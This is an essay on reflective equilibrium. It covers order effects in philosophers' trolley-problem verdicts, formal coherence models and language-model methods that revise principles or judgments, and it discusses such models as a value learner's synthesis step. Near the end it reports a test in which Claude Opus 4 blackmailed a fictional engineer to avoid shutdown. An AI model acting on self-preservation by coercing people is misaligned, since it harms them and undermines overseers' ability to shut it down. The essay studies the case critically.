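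Half of the participants read Drop instead of Push. In Drop, a person pulls a lever to drop someone through a trapdoor in front of the boxcar. The order effect was about the same size, with 46 per cent rating Drop and Switch as equivalent in one order and 70 per cent in the other.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no level of expertise or reflection that protected people from the order effect. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each scenario, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This roughly doubled the time people took, but did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or claimed expertise on these cases. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the actions as equivalent rose from 26 to 56 per cent when Switch came second. This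 shift was larger than among the other philosophers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that others have since confirmed the findings.

The evidence that order also affects philosophers' principles is weaker. At the end of the 2012 questionnaire, participants said whether it is worse to use a person's death as a means of saving several people than to cause it as a side effect. The *doctrine of the double effect* holds that it is worse, and is a common explanation of why one may divert the trolley but not push the man. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read Switch first, and 46 per cent if they had read Push first.

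The questionnaire also included a pair of scenarios about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and another who hits a girl. When the order of both pairs encouraged people to treat the scenarios in each pair differently, 70 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 per cent when the order encouraged equal treatment. Among people with a doctorate and a specialisation or competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent. All of them had read every scenario before they answered the question about the doctrine, so they all had the same information.

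But the effect did not reappear in 2015, when 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading Push or Drop first. The second study differed from the first in leaving out the moral luck scenarios and adding questions about risky choices after the trolley cases and before the question about principles. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few to confirm or rule out an effect of the original size. The safest conclusion is that order clearly changes philosophers' verdicts on cases and may sometimes change their principles too.

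Schwitzgebel interprets the 2012 results as *rationalisation*, in which philosophers choose principles afterwards to justify verdicts that have other causes. In a comment on his article, Jeremy Pierce objected that finding a principle to account for one's judgments about cases is a legitimate way of doing ethics. Goodman would have agreed. Only someone who judges Switch and Push differently has a reason to look for a principle that separates them. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem is the influence of factors that the philosophers would not endorse. Nobody thinks that the order of two scenarios in a questionnaire is a reason to believe that using someone as a means is worse than harming her as a side effect.

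These experiments don't test reflective equilibrium as a whole. In the 2015 study, the median time for a trolley scenario was between 34 and 98 seconds, depending on the instructions and whether the scenario came first or second. The method's defenders have months or years of reflection in mind. Schwitzgebel mentioned that in a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, he and Cushman saw no strong relation between the order in which philosophers present the cases and the views they defend. Another commenter, Aaron Maltais, suggested telling philosophers about the order effect and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought this might reduce the effect, but might also strengthen it by making people more anxious to be consistent. He added that a stable answer is not necessarily correct.

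Longer reflection might not help if a whole profession encountered the cases in the same order. Michael Otsuka raised this possibility about Thomson's Loop case. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one. Philosophers first encountered Loop alongside the ordinary trolley case, and many think diverting is permissible in both. Otsuka showed a class of undergraduates the bridge case first and then a variant of Loop, and most of those willing to give an opinion said diverting was wrong. A show of hands in one lecture is weak evidence, but if he is right, a view that experts have shared for decades may depend on which paper appeared first.

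A model that considers every sentence at once cannot remove an order effect that is already in its input. Suppose Anna gives account a weight of 0.70, as she did when she got stuck at 0.950. If she thought about the switch first and judged that the bystander may divert the trolley, the loop confirms this judgment. If she thought about the bridge first and therefore judged that he may not, the loop leads her to the principle about letting five die, and she forbids diverting the trolley. The result depends on which case she considered first, even though the loop treats all her judgments alike and has no record of their order.

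## Language models that adjust judgments or principles

In the simulations described above, the sentences are symbols or short examples written by hand. A language model, a program trained to predict text, can work with opinions in ordinary words, so it could run the adjustment loop on things people actually say. Researchers have built several methods that resemble half of the loop, revising either principles or judgments, mostly for other purposes.

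### Inheriting a majority's contradictions

The closest precedent comes from Kyle Richardson and Gregor Betz, who also co-developed the Beisbart–Betz–Brun model. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson 2022) tries to explain why language models contradict themselves. One language model they tested placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. They suspected that training a model on texts by many authors in effect puts each sentence to a separate vote.

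Such votes can produce a contradiction even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three people answer three questions about the trolley:

| | Is it always wrong to kill one person to save five? | Does diverting the trolley mean killing one person to save five? | Is it wrong to divert the trolley? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene | yes | yes | yes |
| Jack | yes | no | no |
| Karen | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

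This is the *discursive dilemma*. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) traces the theory of such votes to Kornhauser and Sager's doctrinal paradox and to Philip Pettit's work on the dilemma. Christian List and Pettit turned the dilemma into an impossibility theorem. It requires at least three sentences that are inconsistent together although any two are compatible.

Changing any one of the majority's answers removes the contradiction and leaves a set of answers that matches one person's in full. Changing the first answer gives Karen's view, changing the second gives Jack's, and changing the last gives Irene's. The vote counts provide no reason to prefer one change over another, because each majority answer won by two to one.

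To test their suspicion, Betz and Richardson needed to know exactly what each author believed, so they simulated the authors. They used an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which one can read as "is taller than" and "is shorter than". Each author had a consistent ranking of some of the 200 people and wrote texts that drew conclusions from it, for example that if person 2 is taller than person 1, and person 1 is taller than person 9, then person 2 is taller than person 9. Betz and Richardson simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors, which differed in how many beliefs the authors shared and in whether the authors could express all their beliefs. Each society produced 101,000 texts, and they trained a separate language model on each society's texts.

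They then hid the relation in a sentence, recorded the probability that the model gave to "taller", and treated this as its degree of belief. For most sentences on which nearly all authors had an opinion they could express, it was close to the share of authors who accepted the sentence. To measure contradictions, they took three sentences that cannot all be true and calculated:

violation = lowest degree of belief + second lowest degree of belief − 1

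A result above zero is a violation. If we use the trolley votes as degrees of belief, each of the majority's three answers gets 2/3, and the violation is 1/3.

Some models violated up to one in five of these constraints. Models also tended to violate more constraints when the votes in their society violated more, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude that voting sentence by sentence causes the contradictions. It probably causes some of them, but a correlation of this size leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

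### Training a model on its own conclusions

Betz and Richardson then tried to remove the contradictions by a procedure inspired by reflective equilibrium. Each model went through 600 rounds of the following steps:

1. The researchers' program picks 200 sentences to which the model gives a high probability.
2. The model continues each sentence into five short texts.
3. The program keeps well-formed sentences from the texts that the model scores highest.
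4. The program hides the relation in these sentences and trains the model to fill it in.

The model has learned to write texts that draw conclusions, so it sometimes writes a conclusion it had given a low probability. Training on this conclusion then raises its probability. In societies of 15 authors who disagreed a lot and could express only some of their beliefs, the share of violated constraints fell from roughly 15 per cent to less than 4 per cent. Further training on the authors' original texts brought no comparable improvement.

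The changes became smaller over time, and the models approached a stable state. In many cases the degrees of belief first moved towards the middle, then gradually back towards 0 or 1 while the contradictions continued to decline, so the models did not become consistent merely by becoming undecided. This is better than the linear variant with local search, whose agents often became consistent by giving up nearly all their opinions.

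Betz and Richardson say that the models undergo reflective equilibration, which they define as a series of small revisions that improve the logical fit between beliefs and eventually reach a stable state. This definition leaves out the distinction between theory and commitments, and they note that it resembles Thagard's networks. Every sentence in the artificial language compares the heights of two people, so the language can't express the rule that these comparisons are transitive, and the model can never revise it. Goodman's procedure, by contrast, allowed people to amend rules as well as judgments.

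The procedure also does not require the final beliefs to stay close to the authors' opinions. Each round starts from sentences to which the model already assigns high probability, but there is no penalty for drifting from the original beliefs. If a model learned from Irene, Jack and Karen, self-training might well lead it to one of their three views. Small differences in the starting probabilities could determine which one, without any input from the three people.

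The experiment also can't show that the models became more accurate, because the societies had no true ranking to check them against. Betz and Richardson leave open whether the procedure would work on ordinary language. DebateLab@KIT describes the paper as one of a pair with Betz and Richardson's *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), which treats language models as epistemic agents.

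### Making answers follow principles

Other methods keep the principles fixed and revise what the model writes. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a *constitution*, a list of principles in ordinary language such as "Do not employ stereotypes based on race". Given the constitution, the model drafts an answer and then rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If every rating is at least 3, the user receives the draft. Otherwise the model critiques the draft and revises it.

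The model decides whether to revise a draft by its lowest rating, so a draft rated 3 on all four principles passes, but one rated 5, 5, 5 and 2 is revised. In the Beisbart–Betz–Brun model, by contrast, a theory's good fit with most commitments can make up for a bad mismatch. Using the lowest rating makes sense for people who mainly want to avoid serious violations, which Bell and colleagues report Reflect is particularly effective at reducing.

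*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, by Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), trains models to critique and revise their drafts without detailed prompts. The models first imitate examples written largely by a more capable model, each with 8 to 15 randomly drawn principles. They then earn rewards when another language model judges that a revision improved the draft. The researchers trained five models and tested them on principles not used in training. Across the five models, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers in 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of comparisons with models that only had the principles in their instructions, and in 66.8 to 86.9 per cent of comparisons with models explicitly prompted to critique and revise.

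These figures measure how well an answer follows the principles, not whether the principles are good, because the judge was given the same principles. The researchers also chose how readily the models revise. They removed some of the first-stage examples in which the model kept its draft, so the model revised its draft in two thirds of those that remained.

If Anna started with the principle that lying is always wrong and had only this half of the loop, she could not amend the principle when the man with the knife asked where her friend was hiding. Language models resist some principles in practice. Reflect generally failed to get a model to abandon its safety training, and Reflect-Reasoning did not appear to weaken that training even when the constitution was harmful. This resistance resembles Anna's firm judgment about the knife, but no one amends the principle as a result, so it remains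 in the constitution for the next question.

### Inferring principles from choices

The opposite approach is to keep the judgments fixed and look for principles that account for them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start from a collection of choices in which a person has picked the better of two texts. They look for the constitution that best allows a language model to reproduce the choices:

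maximise agreement(original choices, choices under constitution c), where c has at most n principles

The method first uses a language model to suggest principles that might explain each choice. A program then groups similar principles and keeps one from each group, and the model tests each remaining principle on all the choices. The program discards principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than a tenth of the choices. From the rest, it keeps the n principles whose correct verdicts most outnumber their incorrect ones.

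This comes close to the step in which Anna holds her commitments fixed and chooses a theory. Agreement corresponds to account. The limit on the number of principles substitutes for systematicity, but only crudely, because a constitution gains nothing by having fewer than n principles.

Findeis and colleagues also tested the method on reversed choices, in which the worse text counted as the better one. In the larger test, which used 324 comparisons to infer the constitution and 324 to test it, a model with the inferred constitution agreed with 61 per cent of the reversed choices, compared with 34 per cent for a model without one. In a small artificial example, the choices favoured false, useless and impolite answers, and the method often found principles close to those preferences.

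The method can therefore turn bad judgments into bad principles, as critics of reflective equilibrium would expect. This is useful if someone reads the principles and then reconsiders the choices, which is the step of reflective equilibrium that the method leaves out. Findeis and colleagues recommend the method for finding biases in data.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, by Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), adds a step similar to one Goodman described. Their version, ICAI+, discards principles that rarely apply or are often wrong. If a principle is only moderately accurate, a language model rewrites it using examples of where it succeeds and fails. Anna amended her principle about lying in the same way after thinking about the knife.

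On average, a language model reproduced 64.5 per cent of the choices when it applied the original principles and slightly more, 65.5 per cent, when it applied the refined ones. The choices never change, so a careless mistake counts against every principle that would have corrected it.

### Relabelling for coherence

A third group of methods revises judgments without any explicit principles. *Internal Coherence Maximization*, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) present in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, starts with a collection of claims that have no labels. The aim is to label each claim true or false so that the labels fit together. The score of a set of labels is:

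score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of inconsistencies

The first part, *mutual predictability*, is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. The second part penalises simple contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same maths problem as correct. The weight α determines how much mutual predictability counts.

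The program begins with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes if the score falls, though less often as the search continues. Anna could have used a step like this when she got stuck at 0.950, since she had to accept a lower score to reach a higher one.

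Mutual predictability partly serves the same purpose as systematicity, because it rewards labels that reflect a single concept. It also has a similar weakness, since each label is easy to predict from the others when every claim gets the same one. On a task about which of two answers is more helpful and harmless, the search almost always gave every claim the same label unless the score also penalised contradictions.

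Consistency alone doesn't determine which concept the program should use. Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on a programming test is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Labelling them false, true, false, true is consistent, but so is true, false, true, false. A coherence network that favours no element would score these two labellings equally. The language model's training favours the first, because the model has learned from human texts that people regard honesty as harmless.

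The program's labels work well when a language model already has the relevant concept. Models that learned from these labels judged maths solutions with 77.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.1 per cent for models that learned from correct labels. On common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0 per cent. On helpfulness and harmlessness, models reached 68.0 per cent accuracy with the program's labels and 65.5 per cent with labels from crowdworkers.

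But Wen and colleagues also tried a case in which a person prefers poems that mention the sun. The model had to judge which of two poems was better without any examples of her choices, so it could not guess her taste and did no better than chance. They present this as a limit on which concepts the method can bring out. One should also expect this result from a method without faithfulness, since its score doesn't depend on anyone's actual judgments.

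For the same reason, the method recovers well from bad starting labels. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on common misconceptions fell only moderately. This helps when the labels are factual errors, but if they were Anna's considered judgments about lying, the method could replace them with whatever the model had learned people usually think.

### A theory of why coherence helps

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explicitly connect such methods to reflective equilibrium. They cite the Beisbart–Betz–Brun model and several of its successors, and suggest that philosophers have described possible end states of the process that language models go through. They criticise the philosophical models for using very simple sets of beliefs and usually leaving out learning.

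They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer multiplied by that of the second given the first, and so on. The most coherent set need not contain the most popular answers. In their example, mustard is more common than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more common than mayonnaise on fries. Mayonnaise on both is still more coherent, because the probability that someone uses it on both is 0.3, while that of mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries is 0.175.

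Their main theorem is that favouring coherent answers gives the best guaranteed accuracy, in a limited worst-case sense, when the starting model is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They warn that this doesn't prove the method better than its rivals in ordinary use. The condition is also hard to interpret for moral questions. A model trained on human texts may be close to the process that generates people's opinions, but critics of reflective equilibrium dispute whether those opinions are close to the moral facts, if there are any.

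Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with a small language model on school maths problems. The model revised its answers in view of one another for 40 rounds, and its accuracy on those same problems rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent. Accuracy peaked at an average of 45.9 per cent, usually about halfway through each run, so continuing to optimise coherence eventually made the answers worse.

In preliminary runs, answers that depended only on the latest round sometimes collapsed into a narrow, poor set. Qiu and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model draw on its initial context half the time. This resembles faithfulness, and interestingly they needed it for maths, where nobody has a right to keep an initial opinion. But it anchors the answers to what the model would have said at the start, so it doesn't help a person whose judgments the model would not have guessed.

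The table compares the methods with the three scores in the Beisbart–Betz–Brun model. The comparisons are approximate because most of the methods were not designed to represent a person's moral position.

| Method | What changes | In place of account | In place of systematicity | In place of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betz and Richardson: self-training | Degrees of belief | Nothing, since there is no separate theory | Nothing | Nothing |
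| Bell and colleagues: Reflect | Answers | Ratings on each principle | Nothing | Nothing, though adequate drafts stay as they are |
| Bell and colleagues: Reflect-Reasoning | Answers, and the model that writes them | A judge's comparisons | Nothing | Nothing, though first drafts must not get worse |
| Findeis and colleagues: Inverse Constitutional AI | Principles | Share of choices reproduced | A limit on the number of principles | Nothing needed, since the choices never change |
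| Wen and colleagues: Internal Coherence Maximization | Labels | Nothing explicit | Mutual predictability, in part | Nothing |
| Qiu and colleagues: coherence optimisation | Answers | Nothing explicit | Joint probability, in part | Partial anchoring to the initial context |

### What happens if someone joins the halves

As of October 2026, no published system appears to use a language model that alternately revises explicit principles and judgments until neither changes. One could easily build such a system by inferring a constitution from a person's choices, relabelling the choices to fit it, and repeating both steps.

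Without faithfulness, this loop could stop almost at once. Suppose a constitution reproduces 65 of a person's 100 choices, about the average Clifford and colleagues report. If the program relabels the other 35 to match, the constitution fits every choice and needs no revision. The program has only imposed the first constitution it found on those 35 choices, although the result looks like an equilibrium.

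Suppose we treat each choice as one sentence and use the squared penalties of the Beisbart–Betz–Brun model, with Anna's first weights of 0.55 for account and 0.10 for faithfulness. By hand calculation, this constitution scores highest when the loop overturns 30 of the 35 choices and leaves five unexplained. With equal weights, the loop would overturn only about half of the 35. It could then return to the constitution and look for principles that cover the choices still unexplained. Someone who joined the two halves would therefore have to choose the weights, which the formal models also leave open.

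The loop would also have to determine which choices conflict with the constitution, and this depends on how the constitution is applied. Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of applying the same principles. In one, a language model read the whole constitution and chose the better text. In the other, a language model chose the better text under each principle separately, and the majority choice became the final answer. With the original principles, the two procedures agreed in only 73.4 per cent of comparisons.

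The averages imply that about 24 in 100 choices conflicted with the constitution under both procedures, and another 27 under only one. For more than half of the choices that a loop might overturn, the outcome would then depend on which procedure turned the list of principles into a verdict. With the refined principles of ICAI+, the two procedures agreed in 78.4 per cent of cases.

### Order, wording and repeated questions

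A language model's verdicts can also depend on how someone asks. Betz and Richardson asked Delphi, a model built to give moral verdicts, about a cat and a dog. Delphi answered that it is wrong to hurt the cat so that the dog can survive, wrong to hurt the dog so that the cat can survive, and wrong to let both die. Each question draws attention to a different harm, which may explain the answers. Someone who believes in moral dilemmas, where every option is wrong, could accept all three answers, but they are little help to a person who has to choose.

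A model's choice between two texts may depend on which comes first. Clifford and colleagues swapped the order of the texts to reduce this effect. Findeis and colleagues mention that when a model gives several answers in a row, earlier answers can also influence later ones. They expected this to matter less for comparisons and found their results reliable enough. However, they did not set out to measure moral order effects, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did with philosophers.

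The theory that Qiu and colleagues propose assumes that order makes no difference. Their definition of coherence requires the probability of two answers to be the same whichever comes first:

P(first answer) × P(second answer given the first) = P(second answer) × P(first answer given the second)

This is true of an ideal reasoner who updates on evidence. A language model has to read its examples in some order. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the equation only approximate and that nobody has established how large the error can be, but they argue that it should be small when the examples are well mixed. Someone working through a series of similar moral cases may not supply a well-mixed sequence.

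Even when the order stays the same, a model's verdicts can vary between runs. When Clifford and colleagues compared verdicts on which text a given principle favours, those from the same model agreed only 80.5 per cent of the time, and those from different models agreed 73.0 per cent of the time. The study used everyday comparisons of chatbot answers and did not include the strongest models of 2026, so the figures may not hold for moral cases or better models. But a loop that treats such verdicts as fixed would be partly adjusting to noise.

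One remedy would be to ask the same questions many times, in different orders and words, and take the most common answer to each. This would cancel some of the noise, and it is easier to do with a language model than with philosophers, because each new conversation can start without any memory of the last. But taking the most common answers amounts to a separate vote on each sentence, so trying to remove the order effect this way can create a discursive dilemma. Suppose a model answers the three trolley questions as Irene did in one order, as Jack did in another and as Karen did in a third. Each set of answers is consistent, but the most common answers contradict each other.

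A researcher could instead count complete sets of answers, much as Dellsén compares comprehensive theories. But in this example each set occurs only once, and on a larger topic there might be no repeated sets.

### Who would write the sentences and the arguments

Language models could help write the sentence pool that the formal models take as given. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) describes a method that turns what people write about their values into a constitution.

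They argue that choices alone are not enough. In one example, a user writes that he has "a flurk in my glooben". One reply asks him to rephrase this in English, and a longer one politely asks what the two words mean. A person chose the longer reply and explained that the other seemed snarky and dismissive. From her choice alone, a language model might infer that she likes detail. Choices are also unlikely to reveal principles that current models already follow, because people rarely see those principles broken.

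The method therefore uses both the reasons people give for particular choices and their general statements about how an AI system should behave. A language model rewrites these as principles, a program groups similar ones, and the model summarises each group. Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution to one that Inverse Constitutional AI produced from choices alone, and considered it more morally grounded, coherent and pluralistic.

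This makes the pool less dependent on one author's imagination, but the people who run the method still have to decide what counts as one sentence. For part of the process, they set a threshold for how similar two principles must be before the program merges them. As the example of Emma's promises about the roses and the diaries showed, merging or separating two judgments can determine which morality she adopts, so the choice of threshold could matter a great deal.

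The resulting principles also differ from the sentences in a formal pool. People can follow "Keep answers concise" to varying degrees, and it doesn't imply a definite verdict on any particular answer. A constitution may also include an instruction to be thorough, and Clifford and colleagues point out that a bare list doesn't settle such conflicts. An agent in the formal model would have to give up or restrict one of the principles, whereas a language model that reads the constitution can favour different ones on different occasions.

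The arguments are harder to supply. The self-training experiment suggests that a language model can learn to draw valid conclusions, since the sentences in its texts followed from earlier ones far more often than they contradicted them. But the experiment's language had only four rules of inference. In ordinary language, models often disagree about what a principle implies. If two lists of three arguments agreed on each item as often as a single model agreed with itself in the study by Clifford and colleagues, and the disagreements were independent, the lists would match on all three only about half the time. Even one difference can matter, since deleting one of the trolley pool's three arguments changed Anna's view about the switch.

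More capable models will probably make fewer logical mistakes, and a separate program can check whether an argument is valid once all its premises are explicit. This doesn't settle every disagreement about the list. For example, the trolley pool's argument against diverting the trolley needs the premise that diverting it counts as killing. A language model can add this premise to the pool, where Anna can accept or reject it like any other sentence. If the model leaves the premise out and lists the argument as valid, the list already favors Irene's position over Jack's.

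## Using such a model as a value learner's synthesis step

A value learner has interviewed Anna about the trolley cases, and no single principle on its list accounts for all three of her judgments. It has to settle what she values before it can act for her. If its designers train it on her answers, the training resolves any conflicts somewhere in the system's parameters, and neither Anna nor the designers can easily find out how. The designers could instead feed her answers into something like the Beisbart–Betz–Brun model and let the system act on the result.

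The best argument for using such a model as the synthesis step is that people can check its work. With the weights from Anna's first trolley example, the record of the run would be two lines long. The program adopted the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone, because it outscored her three judgments taken as principles. It then reversed her view about the switch, which lost 0.006 in weighted faithfulness and gained 0.058 in weighted account. Anna can object to a particular line, and might say that faithfulness should count for more or that diverting a trolley is not a way of killing. Faithfulness also limits how far the result can drift from what she said, and most of the language-model methods described above have no such limit.

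Any system that acts on conflicting judgments resolves the conflicts somehow, so the realistic alternative to these rules is a set of rules that nobody has written down. A defender can therefore support the written rules without claiming that they are perfect.

### Earlier proposals

The best-known proposal of this kind is older than the formal models. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a very powerful AI system should do for humanity. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, even though he decided on box A. For everything people care about, the system would work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would act where the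 results for different people agree.

Yudkowsky describes three ways a volition can be hard to act on, and each has a rough counterpart in the formal models. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, like a set of inconsistent commitments. *Spread* is unpredictability in where the extrapolation leads, as when Emma's values depend on a random pick. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Faithfulness measures distance poorly, because Anna might give up five judgments for a reason she grasps at once, or one for a reason she could never follow.

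The system should do less as muddle, spread and distance increase, and this applies more strongly to making things happen than to preventing them. For example, there might be an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a bad reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

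LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says the proposal's two main problems are that it is extremely hard to implement and that human values may not converge. It also reports that Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost immediately after publishing it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, keeps the central idea but reserves it for people who are extremely confident they can align a system with a complicated goal.

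A model of reflective equilibrium would do only a small part of this work. It gives Anna no new facts, and its fixed points are states in which the sentences on one list agree for the time being. Yudkowsky wanted to find what she would want if she knew far more and had thought far more. Nobody has shown that a person has exactly one such end state. Anna might reach different ones depending on the order in which she heard the arguments, or she might never settle.

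Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda is more specific about the synthesis. It starts from *partial preferences*, the small comparisons people make in their own thinking, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor. Each has a strength. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the system sorts these preferences by level, with preferences about other preferences at the higher levels, and aggregates them from the top down into a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible history of the world. The system combines conflicting preferences in a weighted sum, which produces compromises, whereas Goodman's procedure requires a person to amend a rule or give up a judgment. Armstrong says the result is not a reflective equilibrium; a bigot's synthesis would be bigoted unless he also strongly wished to be otherwise.

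Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that companies that align language models already follow much of the method without saying so. They start from messy judgments, filter them, propose principles, test the results and repeat. But they mostly don't revise principles and judgments in light of each other. Developers write a constitution and train a model to follow it, and the model may interpret the principles flexibly, but its difficulties with particular cases don't change the principles. Brophy would weight principles heavily but keep them open to revision, and would test both principles and judgments against background theories from fields such as psychology.

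One of Brophy's examples is a May 2025 test in which Claude Opus 4, a language model made by Anthropic, blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. He takes this as a sign that training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty remains superficial. Perhaps it does, but people already knew that blackmail is wrong without a better synthesis of human values. The developers had failed to make the model act on a value already on their list, and a synthesis step would not fix that because it only improves the list.

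### Choosing the weights by the same method

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. Carlsmith had been inclined to accept this view, but came to doubt that anyone can say which idealised version counts. One of his examples is reflective equilibrium, which requires deciding how much weight to give simplicity against fidelity to intuition. In science, we can prefer the balance that tends to lead to the truth. But if the procedure itself makes its results correct, there is no independent truth to check the balance against.

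A designer could still borrow the weights from science, giving simplicity as much weight in ethics as it has in physics. Carlsmith asks why a standard we adopted for its accuracy should apply where there are no facts to be accurate about. Someone who believes in moral facts has a better reason to borrow it, but she would still have to explain why she expects those facts to be simple.

The weights could also come from Anna. But she may be torn about method as well, and then it is tempting to run the model on her views about method. Here is a small pool for the purpose:

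- m1: In physics, prefer a simple theory to one that fits a few more measurements.
- m2: In ethics, keep a firm judgment even if a simple principle conflicts with it.
- m3: In drafting laws, prefer one clear rule to a list of exceptions.
- m4: Simplicity should always win against particular judgments and measurements.

Anna accepts m1, m2 and m3. The principle m4 implies m1 and m3 and rules out m2, so the pool has the same structure as the trolley pool and the same scores apply. With her original weights, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, she adopts m4 and concludes that simplicity should always win. With weights of 0.05 for systematicity and 0.40 for faithfulness, she keeps all three judgments and rejects m4. By hand calculation, that position scores 0.988, compared with 0.975 for adopting m4 and all its consequences. Each set of weights therefore leads her to a view about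 method that supports those weights.

Carlsmith makes the same point about idealisation in general. If he could brainwash someone into maximising paperclips, he could probably also make her regard the brainwashing as enlightenment, so a person's approval of a procedure after going through it is very weak evidence that the procedure is good. Adding further checks doesn't help either, because each check could contain a mistake that another check would catch. He illustrates this regress with an endless army of copies of himself, none of whom can move until their supervisors arrive.

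Armstrong stops this regress by ordering the levels and fixing the method for the highest one by hand. The designers therefore decide something the person might have decided differently. He hopes that the many ways of setting up the synthesis will all avoid disasters, which is weaker than saying they will agree.

Carlsmith offers a partial reply. Even if a person has many possible idealised selves, hardly any of them will want to spend their lives eating bricks, so some conclusions may survive every reasonable choice, and a designer can look for these. For the original trolley sentences, both sets of weights above imply that the judge must not frame an innocent person and that the bystander on the bridge must not push. The results differ only on the switch and the principle. The system could report this to Anna, who could then think about the switch itself, which is a much better question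 for her than whether faithfulness should have a weight of 0.10 or 0.40.

The formal models avoid another of Carlsmith's worries. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light whose value he can't explain to the real Carlsmith. The real Carlsmith would rather create happy puppies, and can't tell whether his giant counterpart has seen something precious or gone mad. Anna will never face this problem because she works with a list of sentences she understands, but she also can't discover anything that isn't on the list.

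### Who writes the list

The same regress arises in choosing the sentences and arguments. Anna could use reflective equilibrium to decide which principles belong on the list, but she would need another list of considerations to do so. The choice affects the result: in the trolley example, adding one more principle let her keep her view about the switch. This is tolerable for a philosopher working on her own opinions, because she can add a missing principle when she thinks of it, but a value learner's designers choose the list for people who may never see it.

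One remedy is to let anyone add sentences, including people who dislike the current result. This makes the list less likely to leave out a good principle, but it also lets a participant change the outcome by padding the list with unrelated sentences. In an earlier example, a sentence about tax fraud reversed Anna's verdict on the switch. The designers would have to fix the formulas before opening the list to the public.

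### What the system gets out

The model returns a set of accepted sentences and a theory, but a system that has to act usually needs more. Anna's final position rules out killing one person to save five. It doesn't settle what to do if 500 people are on the track, or if diverting the trolley has only a 10 per cent chance of killing anyone. The achievement score can't settle these cases either, because it measures how well her views fit together, not how good or bad an outcome is.

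A designer could add sentences about trade-offs, such as "One may kill one person to save ten", then twenty, forty and so on. Covering the range from five people to about 650,000 this way takes 18 sentences, which, with their negations, allow 387 million possible sets of commitments. That is a large number of sets just to locate one threshold to within a factor of two. Armstrong's utility function handles such questions more naturally, if someone can measure the strengths that go into it.

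Some uses don't require trade-offs, though. If the designers only want a short list of things the system must never do, accepted sentences are a suitable format. This format would also fit Yudkowsky's advice to be slower to act on a "yes" than on a "no".

A case that isn't on the list can cause a different problem by overturning a judgment the system has already confirmed. Suppose Anna gives account a weight of 0.70, systematicity 0.20 and faithfulness 0.10, as she did when she got stuck at 0.950, and the system has confirmed her view that the bystander may divert the trolley. It now asks her about a surgeon who could kill one patient and use his organs to save five. She finds it obvious that the surgeon must not do it, and the principle about letting five die implies the same. The designers add this judgment to her starting commitments and run the model again. By hand calculation, with five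 sentence pairs in the pool, the principle now scores 0.953 in the first revision against 0.925 for her list of four judgments, and she ends up forbidding the bystander to divert the trolley.

This is defensible, since the surgeon is another case that the principle gets right, and Goodman's method is supposed to let new cases count against old verdicts. But the system may have already acted on the old verdict, and Anna had no reason to expect that an easy question about surgery would change what it did about trolleys. A designer could leave her theory unchanged and have a language model apply it to new cases. In the study by Clifford and colleagues, however, two ways of applying the same list of principles agreed in only about three quarters of comparisons.

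### Dividing a large topic

Exact search is too slow for topics of realistic size, and nobody knows how well local search does on them. A designer might therefore divide people's values into small topics and run the model on each.

This can bring back the conflicts that the step was meant to remove. Suppose one run covers the switch and the principle about letting five die, and another covers the judge, the bridge and the same principle. In the first run, Anna makes her judgment about the switch her theory and rejects the principle, and in the second she adopts it. Both results score a perfect 1 but contradict each other, so the system needs another way to combine them.

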